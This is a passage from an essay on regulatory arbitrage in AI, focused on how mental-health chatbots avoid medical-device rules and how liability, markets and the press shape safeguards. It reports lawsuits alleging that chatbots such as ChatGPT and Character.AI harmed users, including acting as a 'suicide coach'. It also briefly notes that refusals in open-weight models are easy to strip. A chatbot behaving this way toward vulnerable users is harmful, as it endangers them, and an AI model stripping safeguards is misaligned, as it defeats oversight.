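A government can respond when companies leave its heavier category, and sensible companies will take that into account. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model this as a game in *AI regulation* (2025). First, a government decides whether to regulate a technology, normally only on its own territory, where enforcement is easiest. Companies then comply or evade. By evasion they mean moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still serving customers at home. This can be legal, so it is closer to what other scholars call arbitrage. The government then either tolerates the move or enforces its rules more aggressively, often by extending them to conduct abroad. In a summary for ProMarket, they add a last step, in which companies stay in the market or withdraw.

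Google Books is one of their examples of successful evasion. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defense, and made the service available in Europe without being liable under European copyright law. In another case, a US court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, but Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. Digital services such as chatbots are especially easy to move because customs officers cannot seize them at a port, as they can cars.

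In the global version of the game, governments compete and companies can influence them. A company can share its gains from arbitrage with the country that offers lighter rules. Ireland, for instance, attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation. It gained well-paid jobs and exports, while other EU countries bore some of the costs. The result depends on how much governments disagree and how much companies lose by making a different product for each country.

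| Game | Outcome | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Local | No regulation | The government sees little harm, or thinks policing evasion would cost too much |
| Local | Compliance | Evasion is too expensive, or companies expect the government to block it |
| Local | Partial evasion | Some companies comply, while others evade and the government cannot fully stop them |
| Local | Withdrawal | The rules are very costly and evasion is too expensive or unlikely to work |
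| Global | Multiple local regimes | Countries tolerate some arbitrage, and companies can adapt their products cheaply |
| Global | Harmonization | Differences become so costly that countries agree on common rules |
| Global | Unilateral imposition | Companies adopt one strict market's rules everywhere, known as the Brussels effect |
| Global | Fragmentation | Countries insist on their own rules even if products become worse or more expensive |

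Partial evasion is the local outcome that best fits the first view, because products that follow the rules then compete for the same users as products that do not. Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is relatively rare, even among digital companies, partly because companies know that governments can retaliate. This is a problem for the view, but their model is about moving between countries. The maker of the stress chatbot only has to rewrite its claims, so extending US law abroad would not affect it. The FDA would have to change which products count as wellness products.

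Companies could then adapt to the new boundary. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates a market in which companies can improve the signal that a regulator measures without changing what they do. When the simulated regulator only kept adapting its rules, consumer harm fell from 0.202 to 0.194 on the model's scale, or about 4%. The effect on companies' conduct near the legal boundary was tiny and statistically unstable. The simulation does not estimate any real market, so the 4% is not a forecast. It suggests that companies' reports to a regulator can improve every year with hardly any benefit to users.

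Placing duties on the wrong company may even make products less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a company that makes a general-purpose AI and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In their model, weak safety rules that bind only the specialists can reduce safety, plausibly because the general-purpose AI's maker does less safety work when it knows the specialists must meet a minimum anyway. This matters for laws that put most duties on specialized products, though the result is theoretical and depends on the rules being weak.

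Lancieri and colleagues expect AI regulation to be fragmented, with occasional bursts of cooperation. They warn that companies may play governments off against each other in a race to the bottom. In the ProMarket summary, they say that President Trump's January 2025 executive order, which rescinded several AI safety measures, may encourage companies to move operations to the United States.

### When countries compete to deregulate

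Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that a race to deregulate defeats its own purpose, and disputes the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race and be secure. Companies have used the threat of arbitrage to support this belief. Abiri cites OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. OpenAI and its critics can therefore agree that companies move toward lighter rules but draw opposite conclusions about what governments should do.

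Abiri argues that sacrificing safeguards for speed makes sense only if a temporary speedup from deregulation produces a lasting lead, rules slow development enough to matter, and getting ahead adds more security than the missing safeguards take away. Abiri disputes the first condition by pointing out that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Abiri disputes the third by arguing that dangerous capabilities spread quickly, so a country that races ahead without safeguards soon faces rivals with the same capabilities.

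The evidence on whether rules slow companies down is more mixed. Abiri notes that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress modernized the process, and that a British program for testing financial products under supervision cut authorization times by 40%. Companies that completed the British tests also attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but the regulator may have chosen more promising companies to begin with. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules are a burden. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened US banking rules after the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

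If deregulation brought a lasting advantage, each country might gain by deregulating no matter what the others did, even though all would be safer if none did. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, and countries would need an enforceable agreement to escape it. But if Abiri is right, a country loses even by deregulating alone, since it gives up safeguards for a lead that soon disappears, so it could keep its rules without waiting for a treaty. Abiri thinks countries deregulate anyway because companies profit from it and politicians tend to see competition as zero-sum.

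The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a short lead could still be decisive if the leading AI system helped to build the next one and the advantage compounded. Abiri answers this objection largely with precedents such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. The answer is not very convincing, because chemical weapons do not help to design their successors.

Abiri's claim that good rules cost little also seems to conflict with the argument about arbitrage, because companies would gain little by avoiding rules that were cheap to follow. Both claims can be true if they concern different rules or costs to different parties. An 18-month wait can ruin a startup without affecting a country's technological position, because another company will build the same thing. If companies mostly avoid badly designed rules, governments could reduce arbitrage by improving those rules without lowering the protection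 they offer.

### What would refute the argument

The third premise, that lighter categories omit duties, is mainly a matter of law. Wellness products do avoid FDA review, but other duties remain. *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices* (Craven, 2026) quotes Gregory Curfman, executive editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, as saying that the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission together provide a "meaningful but limited framework" for wellness products. The premise would be false for any safeguard that consumer protection law or a state law required anyway.

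The other premises are empirical. Simon and colleagues report that the limited data on device development suggest that more regulation raises expense and time to market. Company accounts that separated spending on safeguards from spending on paperwork would be a better test of the premise about cost. If the safeguards were cheap, companies would have little reason to drop them, however expensive the regulatory category was.

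The claim that users cannot see safeguards would be wrong if people could reliably identify the safer of two chatbots and chose it even when it cost more. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), an evolutionary game model of users, AI developers and regulators, concludes that users who can tell safe systems from unsafe ones are vital to effective regulation. If users could tell the difference, a company could lose customers by cutting safeguards that no law required. Users might not need to inspect products themselves if journalists or independent testers did.

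To test whether a missing duty leads to missing safeguards, researchers would have to compare similar products in different regulatory categories. There are already counterexamples. Reason (2025) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have added protections for users in distress to chatbots that are not regulated as devices. A few large companies may not represent the typical maker, but it would be strong evidence against the premise if products in lighter categories generally did as well as regulated ones in the same tests.

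Faster growth is the hardest premise to test, because wellness apps may be growing for reasons unrelated to their legal category, such as price. The FDA's January 2026 guidance allows a better comparison, because it eased the rules for wearables much more than for chatbots. If the lighter category drives growth, blood-pressure wearables should have entered the market and gained users faster after that date, relative to both their earlier trend and the chatbots. If they did not, the advantage in the invented example would have failed to appear in a market where companies could have used it.

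## The view that lighter rules let useful products reach people

The maker of the stress chatbot gains 15 months of sales by choosing the wellness route, and anxious people gain 15 months of use, perhaps at a lower price. Defenders of lighter rules point first to the benefit for these users. They argue that legislators wrote the heavier rules with other products in mind, that such rules often protect established companies, and that people who can't get a regulated product may end up with nothing. If they are right, a company's move to a lighter category may be evidence that the heavier rules are wrong.

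### Rules written for other products

*Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason* in December 2025, opposes regulating wellness chatbots as medical devices. It argues that these chatbots are closer to educational software than to clinical care because they teach coping skills but do not evaluate users or tailor medical interventions to them. The article accepts device rules for Rejoyn and DaylightRx, two apps that their makers sell as treatments for diagnosed conditions. It objects to imposing the same costs, including an annual registration fee of $11,423, on companies that make more modest claims about their products.

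The FDA meeting that prompted the article was narrower than the magazine implies. According to Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025), the committee focused on a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression, which would be a device by Reason's own test. The article also reports that Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth, reduced depressive symptoms by 51%. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that such chatbots treat nothing. A company that advertised the figure would probably be making a medical claim.

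The registration fee is a small part of the cost. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that writes about FDA routes, says Kintsugi spent $16 million on regulatory work alone, more than half of the startup's total spending. It also says Kintsugi never filed its De Novo application, but Kintsugi's slides for the FDA mention a De Novo submission, so the account may not be reliable. In *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, the startup's founder, Chang, attributes its closure to timing, luck and a distressed market.

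There is better evidence that the rules fit generative AI badly. According to the regulatory affairs society RAPS, the FDA concedes that tests for software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs may not suit generative AI. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a diabetes app that the company UpDoc calls the first medical software with a language model for patients, but in the same product category as drug dose calculators. The law firm Steptoe explains that a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose while the language model handles the conversation. The maker of a therapy chatbot could not easily separate treatment from conversation in this way, because the chatbot treats patients by talking with them.

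The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) takes a more moderate position in its October comments to the FDA. It supports rating devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, but it wants the FDA to use these ratings to decide how much evidence a maker needs, without drawing sharp lines between classes. The Chamber warns that if a small change in a device's description greatly changes its maker's duties, manufacturers "may design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". Critics of arbitrage worry about the same incentive, but many of them would respond by moving more products into the more heavily regulated class.

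Some of the people making the access argument would profit if regulators accepted it. The Chamber's members include device manufacturers and companies that provide the underlying AI models. Reason quotes a submission to the FDA from Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash, and takes its figures on Ash from a study by its developers. In that ten-week study, 72% of users reported feeling less lonely, but Reason mentions no comparison group, and some lonely people would have felt better after ten weeks anyway.

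Some organizations that do not sell chatbots share the concern. IEAI, an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, warns that the bans on AI therapy in Illinois and Nevada could have unintended consequences for whole populations. Reason's *Maybe AI Therapists Will Suck. That Doesn't Mean We Should Ban Them* argues that a person can doubt that AI therapy works and still oppose sweeping state rules.

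### Old rules that protect incumbents

Many American cities began limiting the number of taxis in the 1930s, when there were too many cabs and fares were low. In New York, the price of a medallion, the permit to operate a cab, fell from more than $1 million in 2013 to less than $200,000 in 2016, according to *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (Kang, 2024). By then, Uber and Lyft had entered the market without medallions. The fall suggests that buyers had mostly been paying for protection from competition.

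Benjamin Edelman and Damien Geradin called this kind of entry "spontaneous private deregulation". Mercatus Center's *A Disruptive Innovation Like Uber Is Not 'Spontaneous Deregulation'* responds by proposing the term "regulatory bricolage", for companies repairing rules that regulators should have fixed long ago. It argues that medallions and occupational licenses keep competitors out, while studies rarely find that they guarantee quality. It adds that platforms have their own safeguards, such as driver ratings, which get a faster response than a complaint about a taxi.

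The Mercatus Center limits its argument to old rules that serve only incumbents. Taxi rules also protected passengers. Uber and Lyft operated without medallions, but they also argued that they were exempt from minimum insurance requirements and from fingerprinting drivers. Passengers can rate a car's cleanliness, but ratings can't replace these safeguards because passengers can't see whether a driver is insured.

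Device law also differs from a medallion system because it doesn't limit the number of products. It can still protect large companies from startups that cannot afford years of review. But a medallion had a resale price that showed what the protection was worth, and FDA authorization has no such price.

Kang, a law professor at Northwestern, argues that companies can improve the law by defying rules whose scope is unclear. If Uber had asked permission first, regulators might have refused before most people had ever ordered a car by phone. Because Uber started without permission, the public could try the service and officials had to decide whether the old rules still made sense, a process Kang calls a "quasi-referendum".

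In Miami-Dade County, for example, passengers had to book any hired car other than a taxi at least an hour ahead and pay a high minimum fare. Uber operated there anyway with more than 10,000 drivers and paid the drivers' fines. When the head of the county commission proposed a bill that Uber opposed, the company asked its customers to protest, and the bill's sponsor withdrew it within days. The county later scrapped many of its rules for taxis as well.

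The public does not always support the company. In 2016, Austin residents voted 56% to 44% against Uber and Lyft on the city's ride-hailing rules, which included fingerprinting. Both companies left, and most residents had little trouble without them. In New York City, complaints about rising rents and noisy guests helped turn people against Airbnb, and the city strictly enforced its limits on short-term rentals. Kang takes such defeats as evidence that the strategy works only with public support. But Uber and Lyft later got the rules they wanted despite losing the Austin vote, because the Texas legislature overrode the city's rules.

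Kang limits the argument to rules that elected governments enforce, because a company's popularity doesn't deter competitors or injured customers from suing. Even within that limit, the referendum can be unfair. By Kang's account, Uber cut fares to almost nothing in many places, so the public was judging the service at a price that could not last. And when Uber still used only registered limousine drivers, it lobbied cities to prosecute Lyft for using unregistered ones.

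Popularity would be an even poorer guide to chatbots, because passengers soon learn whether a car arrives, but most people never find out how a chatbot would respond to them in a crisis. Users and the wider public may also disagree about whether chatbots help. In a poll by the health research organization KFF (2026), 85% of adults who had used AI for mental health advice were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers. The Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that more Americans said chatbots hurt than help people who use them for support with loneliness, depression or stress, though many were unsure.

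### The comparison with no product

People who make the access argument compare a lightly regulated product with what its users would otherwise have had, which for many people who need mental health care is nothing. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that 137 million Americans lived in areas with a shortage of mental health professionals in December 2025. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* cites a World Health Organization survey in which 35.5% to 50.3% of serious cases in high-income countries had received no treatment in the past year. Even among people treated for major depression, only 23% received care that met minimum standards. Comparing a chatbot with an excellent therapist therefore holds it to a standard that much human care does not meet.

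A less safe product can reduce total harm if it is better than nothing and enough of its users previously had nothing. In an invented example, 1 million people need help. Each year, a severe crisis affects 20 in every 1,000 people who use no product, 10 in every 1,000 who use a reviewed device, and 16 in every 1,000 who use an unreviewed wellness app. At first, only the device is on sale. It has 100,000 users and the other 900,000 people have nothing, so there are 19,000 crises a year.

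The app then attracts 350,000 users, of whom 50,000 switch from the device and 300,000 had nothing before. Those who switch have 300 more crises and the others have 1,200 fewer, so the total falls by 900, to 18,100.

Write m for the number of app users who had nothing and s for the number who switch from the device. If the crisis rates are n with no product, a with the app and d with the device, total harm falls when:

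m (n − a) > s (a − d)

At these rates, the app produces a net benefit if it attracts more than 1.5 people who had nothing for each person it takes from the device, and it attracts six. If the app were worse than nothing, no number of new users would produce a net benefit.

Among people who use either product, the crisis rate rises from 10 to about 15 per 1,000, even though fewer people are harmed overall.

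The app might also attract people who would otherwise see a therapist. To cancel the gain, 112,500 of them would have to switch to the app, if therapy had kept their rate at 8 per 1,000.

Surveys suggest that only a minority of people who use AI for health information have no alternative. In the KFF poll, 19% of these users said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. A larger group, 65%, wanted quick information or support. The access argument is stronger for uninsured adults, 30% of whom had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. HealthDay (2026) reports that 14% of recent users in a Gallup survey were unable to pay for a doctor's visit, while 27% did not want to pay for one.

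Verasight asked a more direct question in *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else*, a September 2025 survey of 353 adults. About 17% said that without a chatbot they would have nobody to talk to about their mental health, while 53% said they would rely on friends and family. Only 22% were routinely seeing a professional, so many of those with someone to talk to may still have had no treatment.

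Other people use AI alongside professional care. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026) reports that more than half of the users in the Gallup survey consulted AI before or after seeing a doctor. For them, the right comparison is between a doctor alone and a doctor plus a chatbot.

Some evidence suggests that AI replaces care. Ueda (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 from a commercial panel. Of the 511 AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional, 28% reported going less often since they started using AI for support. The survey can't show whether they needed less help or lost help they needed. People with suicidal thoughts had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users, so the wellness market is not limited to people with mild stress.

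Strict rules for specialized products could also send people to general chatbots. Woebot's therapy chatbot relied on scripts, and its founder told Aguilar (2025) that FDA requirements were a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. The company retired the app in June 2025, four years after the FDA gave Woebot's program for postpartum depression a Breakthrough designation, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Former users could still turn to ChatGPT, which the FDA had not reviewed for therapy. If many did, the stricter rules may have made them less safe. But *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* attributes Woebot's shutdown partly to a broader preference for generative systems, so some users might have left anyway.

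### Whether the missing safeguards mattered

Even if users benefit from a lightly regulated product, the safeguards it lacks may be worth having. In a trial of the chatbot Therabot, users had meaningfully lower symptoms after eight weeks than people who did not use it. But a human monitored every interaction and intervened if a response was harmful or not evidence-based, according to Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025). The trial therefore provides little evidence of how the chatbot would perform without this monitoring, which a cheap app with millions of users could hardly afford.

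Some products may also be worse than nothing. Joe Braidwood, who closed Yara AI because he considered it too dangerous, told Fortune (2025) that a small startup could not resolve on its own whether models trained on internet text were right for this work. His doubts had made him reluctant to pitch to an interested investor, even though the company had run out of money.

Defenders of lighter rules can reply that device law bundles useful safeguards with other requirements, and that meeting them all is expensive. A safeguard can therefore be valuable even if the requirements as a whole do more harm than good.

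This is a good argument against putting every chatbot through device review, but it doesn't rule out a law that requires only the useful safeguard. Suppose a law requires the invented app to add crisis referrals, which reduce its crisis rate from 16 to 13 per 1,000. If all 350,000 users stay, the law prevents 1,050 crises. It would increase total harm only if its cost drove more than 150,000 users back to having nothing. Kang notes a similar division in ride-hailing, where Uber and Lyft generally agreed to city rules on passenger safety while fighting limits on entry and competition, although they resisted fingerprinting in Austin.

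The view would be much weaker if unreviewed chatbots, without human monitors, proved no better than no chatbot in trials. Such trials would need about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 16 crises per 1,000. Smaller studies can detect whether people feel better on average, but usually not a rare harm.

The view would also be weaker if most new users of wellness chatbots had switched from therapists or reviewed products, or if chatbots kept their users after a state required crisis referrals. Telehealth is an older test case. Relaxed rules widened access to it, and researchers can examine what happened to the safeguards. The argument about incumbents needs separate evidence. If a lighter category opened and neither prices nor the number of sellers changed, the old rules probably had not kept competitors out.

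## The view that liability, reputation and strict markets set the safeguards

In the invented example of the stress chatbot, the maker would drop $1 million worth of safeguards only if it expected to lose less than that in sales, reputation and lawsuits. If outside pressure sets the safeguards, as this view holds, most makers would expect to lose more. A family can sue over a wellness app just as it can over a medical device. A hospital can refuse to buy the app, an app store can remove it, and a newspaper can report what it told a teenager. If one large market has strict rules, the maker may follow them everywhere because a second version would cost too much. Changing the product's legal category would then change the company's paperwork without changing how the product behaves.

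### How the threat of a lawsuit changes a product

In a US product liability case, the plaintiff typically has to show that a product's design was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the product belonged to a regulated category. Being in a more heavily regulated category can even give a company protection that the maker of a wellness app lacks. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review.

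The threat of lawsuits can be large enough to make a safeguard worth its cost. In the invented example of the unreviewed app, crisis referrals prevented 1,050 crises a year among 350,000 users. Suppose the referrals cost $1 million a year, and one preventable crisis in 1,000 ends in a payment to a family. Without referrals, the company can expect about one payment a year, so the referrals pay for themselves if the average payment exceeds roughly $950,000. Legal fees and bad publicity lower that threshold, because the company bears them even if it wins.

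A company that makes this calculation will look for changes that might have prevented the case against it. It could check ages, stop romantic role-play with minors, interrupt very long conversations or train the model to recognize suicidal thoughts. It could also add a disclaimer, which costs almost nothing and may help the company in court more than it helps a user in crisis.

### The suits against Character.AI

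Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that play fictional or real characters, many of which other users created. The company calls it an entertainment platform, a label far removed from that of a medical device. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in early 2024 after a long romantic and sexual relationship with its chatbots. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders that summer in a $2.7 billion deal. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the suit alleged the company had no proper safety measures and did not respond adequately when Setzer mentioned self-harm.

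Character.AI introduced changes to keep minors out of sexual conversations on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Such changes take more than a day to prepare, so the company had either already planned them or known the suit was coming.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the suit against Character.AI and Google over a teenager's suicide. She held that the app is a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters express, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protects what chatbots say. Conway was "not prepared" to treat their output as speech at that stage, the Free Speech Center reports, although she let Character.AI invoke its users' right to receive it. *Addiction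 Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, pointed out that parts of this early ruling, including the claim against Google as a supplier of cloud services, could look quite different once the court had the evidence.

In January 2026, before the court reached that point, the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The companies have not disclosed the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

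By then Character.AI had made a much bigger change. On October 29, 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters from November 25 and would be limited to two hours a day until then. It also introduced a new system for checking ages. The ban affected about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Few regulators would have asked a company to give up a tenth of its audience, so this is the best example of outside pressure leading a company to do more than a legal category required.

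It is harder to say how much the lawsuits influenced the decision. The company's announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators but didn't mention the suits, though a defendant has good reason not to say that a lawsuit made it change its product. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating, and states had begun to pass laws on companion chatbots. All these pressures increased within a few months of each other, and one company's decision isn't enough evidence to separate their effects.

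### The suits against OpenAI

The litigation against OpenAI is larger and unresolved. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, alleges that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". Another suit alleges that it goaded a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas into ignoring his family before he died by suicide. OpenAI denies that its products were responsible for Raine's death. California's courts are handling many of the private suits together, 33 according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* said the families were still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

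States are suing OpenAI as well. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states did so on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight mainly accuse the company of deception for claiming that its harmful products were safe. The states' evidence includes OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. If the states win, companies will find it riskier to break voluntary safety promises and may make fewer of them.

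Some legal claims don't depend on whether a chatbot is a general product or a medical one. In one suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT effectively practiced medicine without a license by designing a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general made a similar allegation against a large companion chatbot company, whose chatbots allegedly gave minors mental health advice. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* advises companies to look at their marketing, the user's experience and any outputs that imply clinical authority. A company that makes no medical claims about its chatbot could therefore still be sued over what the chatbot tells people.

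While these cases were building up, OpenAI announced a system to predict users' ages, revised how ChatGPT responds in sensitive conversations and updated its model specification, the document that describes how its models should behave. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, place these changes alongside the chatbot rules that Australia, California and New York introduced between August and November 2025. They consider OpenAI's approach world-leading on the risks of unhealthy relationships with chatbots, but lacking in accountability and transparency. So a company under pressure may do more than the law requires, but outsiders have little means of checking whether its safeguards work or noticing if it quietly drops them.

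Social media already offers an example of liability shaping safeguards. *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Meta settled with dozens of states in August 2026 and agreed to sweeping changes for minors on its platforms. A settlement like this can work much like regulation, but it binds only one company, and competitors can carry on as before until someone sues them too.

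### Customers, insurers, app stores and the press

A business customer can often learn more about a product than an individual user can. A hospital considering the stress chatbot can ask for test results, records of past failures and a plan for users in crisis, and it can require the maker to promise to cover its losses. The maker would then have to test and monitor the chatbot even when selling it as a wellness app. But when people download a chatbot for themselves, no business customer is there to make these demands.

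An insurer that has to pay claims has reason to ask similar questions. It could charge more for a chatbot without crisis referrals, exclude conversations with minors or refuse cover altogether. To set a sensible price, it needs to know what past cases have cost, but the amounts of confidential settlements like Character.AI's aren't public.

App stores can act faster than courts. Apple or Google could remove a chatbot within a day, and the threat of removal alone might persuade its maker to add an age check or a way to report harmful answers. But the stores cannot easily judge conversations, because a reviewer who tries an app for an hour will probably not see how it responds to someone who has confided in it for months. The stores also depend on what developers tell them. The eight states complain about the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app.

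Press attention can change a product before any court rules on it. In January 2026 Elon Musk restricted the image tools of the chatbot Grok after a wave of non-consensual deepfakes of women and children, a story that Nolan also covered. The restrictions came almost eleven months before the EU's new ban on such systems took effect. But laws against child sexual abuse material already existed, so embarrassment was not the only pressure on the company. News coverage also favors harms that make a good story, which deepfakes of real people do and slightly worse advice to a million users probably doesn't.

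### When companies adopt one market's rules everywhere

Under the Brussels effect, companies adopt the strictest large market's rules in all their markets. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which moved to USB-C worldwide after the EU required phones to have USB-C ports. Apple could have kept its old port in other countries, but it would have had to make two versions of every phone.

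Whether AI companies do the same depends on how much it costs to keep versions apart. Let N be a chatbot's users outside the strict market, c the yearly cost per user of the safeguards that market requires, and k the yearly cost of maintaining a laxer version for everyone else. A single strict version is cheaper when:

c N < k

Suppose the chatbot has 2 million users elsewhere and the safeguard costs $0.50 per user, or $1 million in total. If the safeguard is a filter that engineers can switch off by country for $50,000 a year, the company saves $950,000 by doing so. If it is part of the model's training and a second model would cost $5 million, the company gives everyone the strict version. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for training methods and data than for age checks, warnings and filters, which many chatbot laws require.

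Companies sometimes keep one policy even where they could have several. According to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, Character.AI's users under 18 in Australia lost open-ended chat on November 25, 2025, the same date as in the United States. An American controversy thus changed what Australian teenagers could do. A company might prefer a single policy because it is simpler to run, or because a plaintiff could ask why American children had less protection than others.

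A company can also avoid strict rules by withholding a product. Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple held some of their newest AI models back from Europe or launched them late, saying the law there was unclear. Both companies later released much of what they had held back. Meta announced in March 2025 that its AI assistant was coming to 41 European countries, about 18 months after its US launch and initially only for text. Apple announced the same month that Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, was available on iPhones in the EU, five months after their US release. But Meta's license for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, still barred EU-based companies from using them directly, although Europeans could use products others had built on them.

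These delays are weak evidence about safeguards, because neither Apple nor Meta was avoiding a duty to test its AI for harm. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and Meta paused its launch after the Irish data protection regulator objected to its plans to train on Europeans' posts. The delays do show that a company can cheaply give one region a later or smaller version of an AI product, and the Brussels effect should fail when companies can do this. Lancieri and colleagues think the effect is unlikely for AI in the short to medium term, because governments treat AI as a matter of geopolitical and industrial competition.

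### A safeguard that no specific rule required

The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it released in October 2026. Such material can also help people defend computer systems, so removing it may have made the model less useful to some legitimate customers.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to reduce that risk, but it does not specifically require developers to remove such material. Removing it might still help Moonshot comply if the company offers K3.1 Pro in the EU and the model is above the computing threshold. China's 2023 rules on generative AI mainly concern unlawful content and the sources of training data. The safeguard therefore looks largely voluntary, though Moonshot may have wanted to reassure foreign customers or discourage governments from banning its models.

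Removing material from the training data suits a company that publishes its models' weights, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro in November. Anyone with the weights can strip out a model's refusals fairly easily, but to teach it what was left out, they have to find that material and train the model on it.

### Harms nobody sees and companies with little to lose

Lawsuits and news reports usually come after someone has been hurt. Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors more than a year and a half after Setzer's death and 13 months after his mother sued. Many harms never reach a court. Fraser and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's figures that ChatGPT has more than a million suicide-related conversations every week. Most may do no harm, and some may help, but even if only a tiny share made things worse, 33 lawsuits would cover very few of the people affected. Families who sue also need to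 find the conversations and link them to the harm. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system may not know that one was used.

The threat of damages also depends on what a company can pay. If the maker of the invented app had only $400,000, no family could collect more than that, and one expected payment a year would no longer justify spending $1 million on crisis referrals. Garcia's suit named Google as well as Character.AI, but most small makers have no rich partner that a family could also sue.

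Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The company said that potential liabilities and dealings with regulators had contributed, but its costs were a bigger problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), drawing on 404 Media's reporting, puts the company's spending on computing at $56.1 million from January to August, or about $7 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The company would have lost money even without lawsuits, so its collapse is poor evidence that liability drives unsafe products out of the market.

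Character.AI's platform is set to continue under a new owner. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and the sale is subject to a court hearing on December 7 and 8. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reported that an early draft of the contract left out all nine conditions that state attorneys general had set for any sale. But the final terms exclude the accounts and data of users under 18, and the buyer says it will maintain the platform's safety standards. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reported that the buyer's backer is a New York investment firm, whose identity Character.AI tried to keep secret until a judge required the company to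 reveal it. Smirks and Pangs has hardly any reputation to protect, because it was less than three weeks old when it won the auction.

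## Do rules, or technology and demand, move products into lighter categories?

A lightly regulated product can grow because its maker avoided costly duties, or because the product is new and people want it. Economists have estimated how much each cause contributed to the shift of American mortgage lending toward lightly regulated companies after 2007, but nobody has yet done the same for AI.

### Four new burdens on American banks

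Shadow banks nearly doubled their share of new US home mortgages between 2007 and 2015. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) asked in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* whether tougher rules for banks or better technology explained this. Regulators had tightened the rules after the financial crisis, and companies such as Quicken Loans had begun letting people apply for a mortgage almost entirely online. Because these changes happened in the same years, national figures could not separate their effects.

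The study therefore looked at four burdens that fell on some banks more than others. Regulators made banks hold more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. New rules limited how much banks could count mortgage servicing rights (contracts to collect borrowers' payments) toward that capital. Many banks faced lawsuits over their mortgages. When the Office of Thrift Supervision closed, the lenders it had overseen moved to a more demanding supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

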